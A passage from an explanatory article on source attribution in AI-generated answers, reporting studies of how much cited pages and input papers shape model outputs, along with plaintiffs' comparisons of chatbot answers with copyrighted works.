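The average cited page scored 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.45 for Google, with average distances from the mean of 0.16 and 0.18. With two cited pages, a distance of 0.16 would mean that one supports about 66% of the claims and the other 34%, which is uneven but far from one page supporting all of them.

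Some kinds of page contribute less to an answer than their place in the list suggests. Google's answers cited forums and social media fairly often, but those pages scored 22 points lower than the others cited beside them. Wikipedia scored about 5 points higher. Short pages also seemed to contribute much less when Huang and colleagues scored each page by its best-matching block, but the difference nearly vanished when they averaged over all of a page's blocks, because a long page has more chances to contain one good match.

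Huang and colleagues did not check the machine's judgements by hand. Their score, like coverage, measures whether a page supports an answer, not whether the model used that page, so four pages that repeat one press note would all score well. They also did not work out the smallest number of pages that would cover an answer, as dispersion does, so their data can't show how many answers rest on a single page.

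### One paper out of eight

Removing sources one at a time comes closer to answering that question. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave language models the titles and abstracts of eight recent papers and asked for a research idea in four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. They then ran a leave-one-out test, measuring how much removing each paper changed the model's probabilities for every next token. They counted the paper whose removal changed a part's probabilities the most as that part's leading source.

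In 39.5% of the ideas, one paper led all four parts, and in 79.3% at most two papers led them. If each part's leader were picked at random from the eight papers, these figures would be about 0.2% and 10%. Random picking is too weak a baseline because the parts of one proposal are naturally related, but the gap is very large.

In one example with eight input papers, a single paper accounted for 70% of the measured influence on the core idea and 85% on the approach, while a different paper dominated the motivation. A user who saw all eight papers go in might assume that each had shaped the result.

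Several things weaken the result as evidence of paraphrase. A paper can have the most influence with only slightly more than an eighth of the total. Position in the prompt also mattered. Even after shuffling, the first paper got 22% to 35% of the influence, depending on the model, while no other position averaged more than about 16%. The analysis covered only mid-sized open models and machine-learning topics. An idea can also depend mostly on one paper and still add something to it, and the experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study would have scored such an idea 3 or lower.

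### Examples from the courts

Plaintiffs have also compared chatbot answers with the articles and books they may come from, as in the lawsuits over George R. R. Martin's novels and Cohere's news summaries. They pick the most damaging outputs they can find and often write the prompts that produce them. Their exhibits can prove that a model can follow an article closely, but estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many answers the complaint left out.
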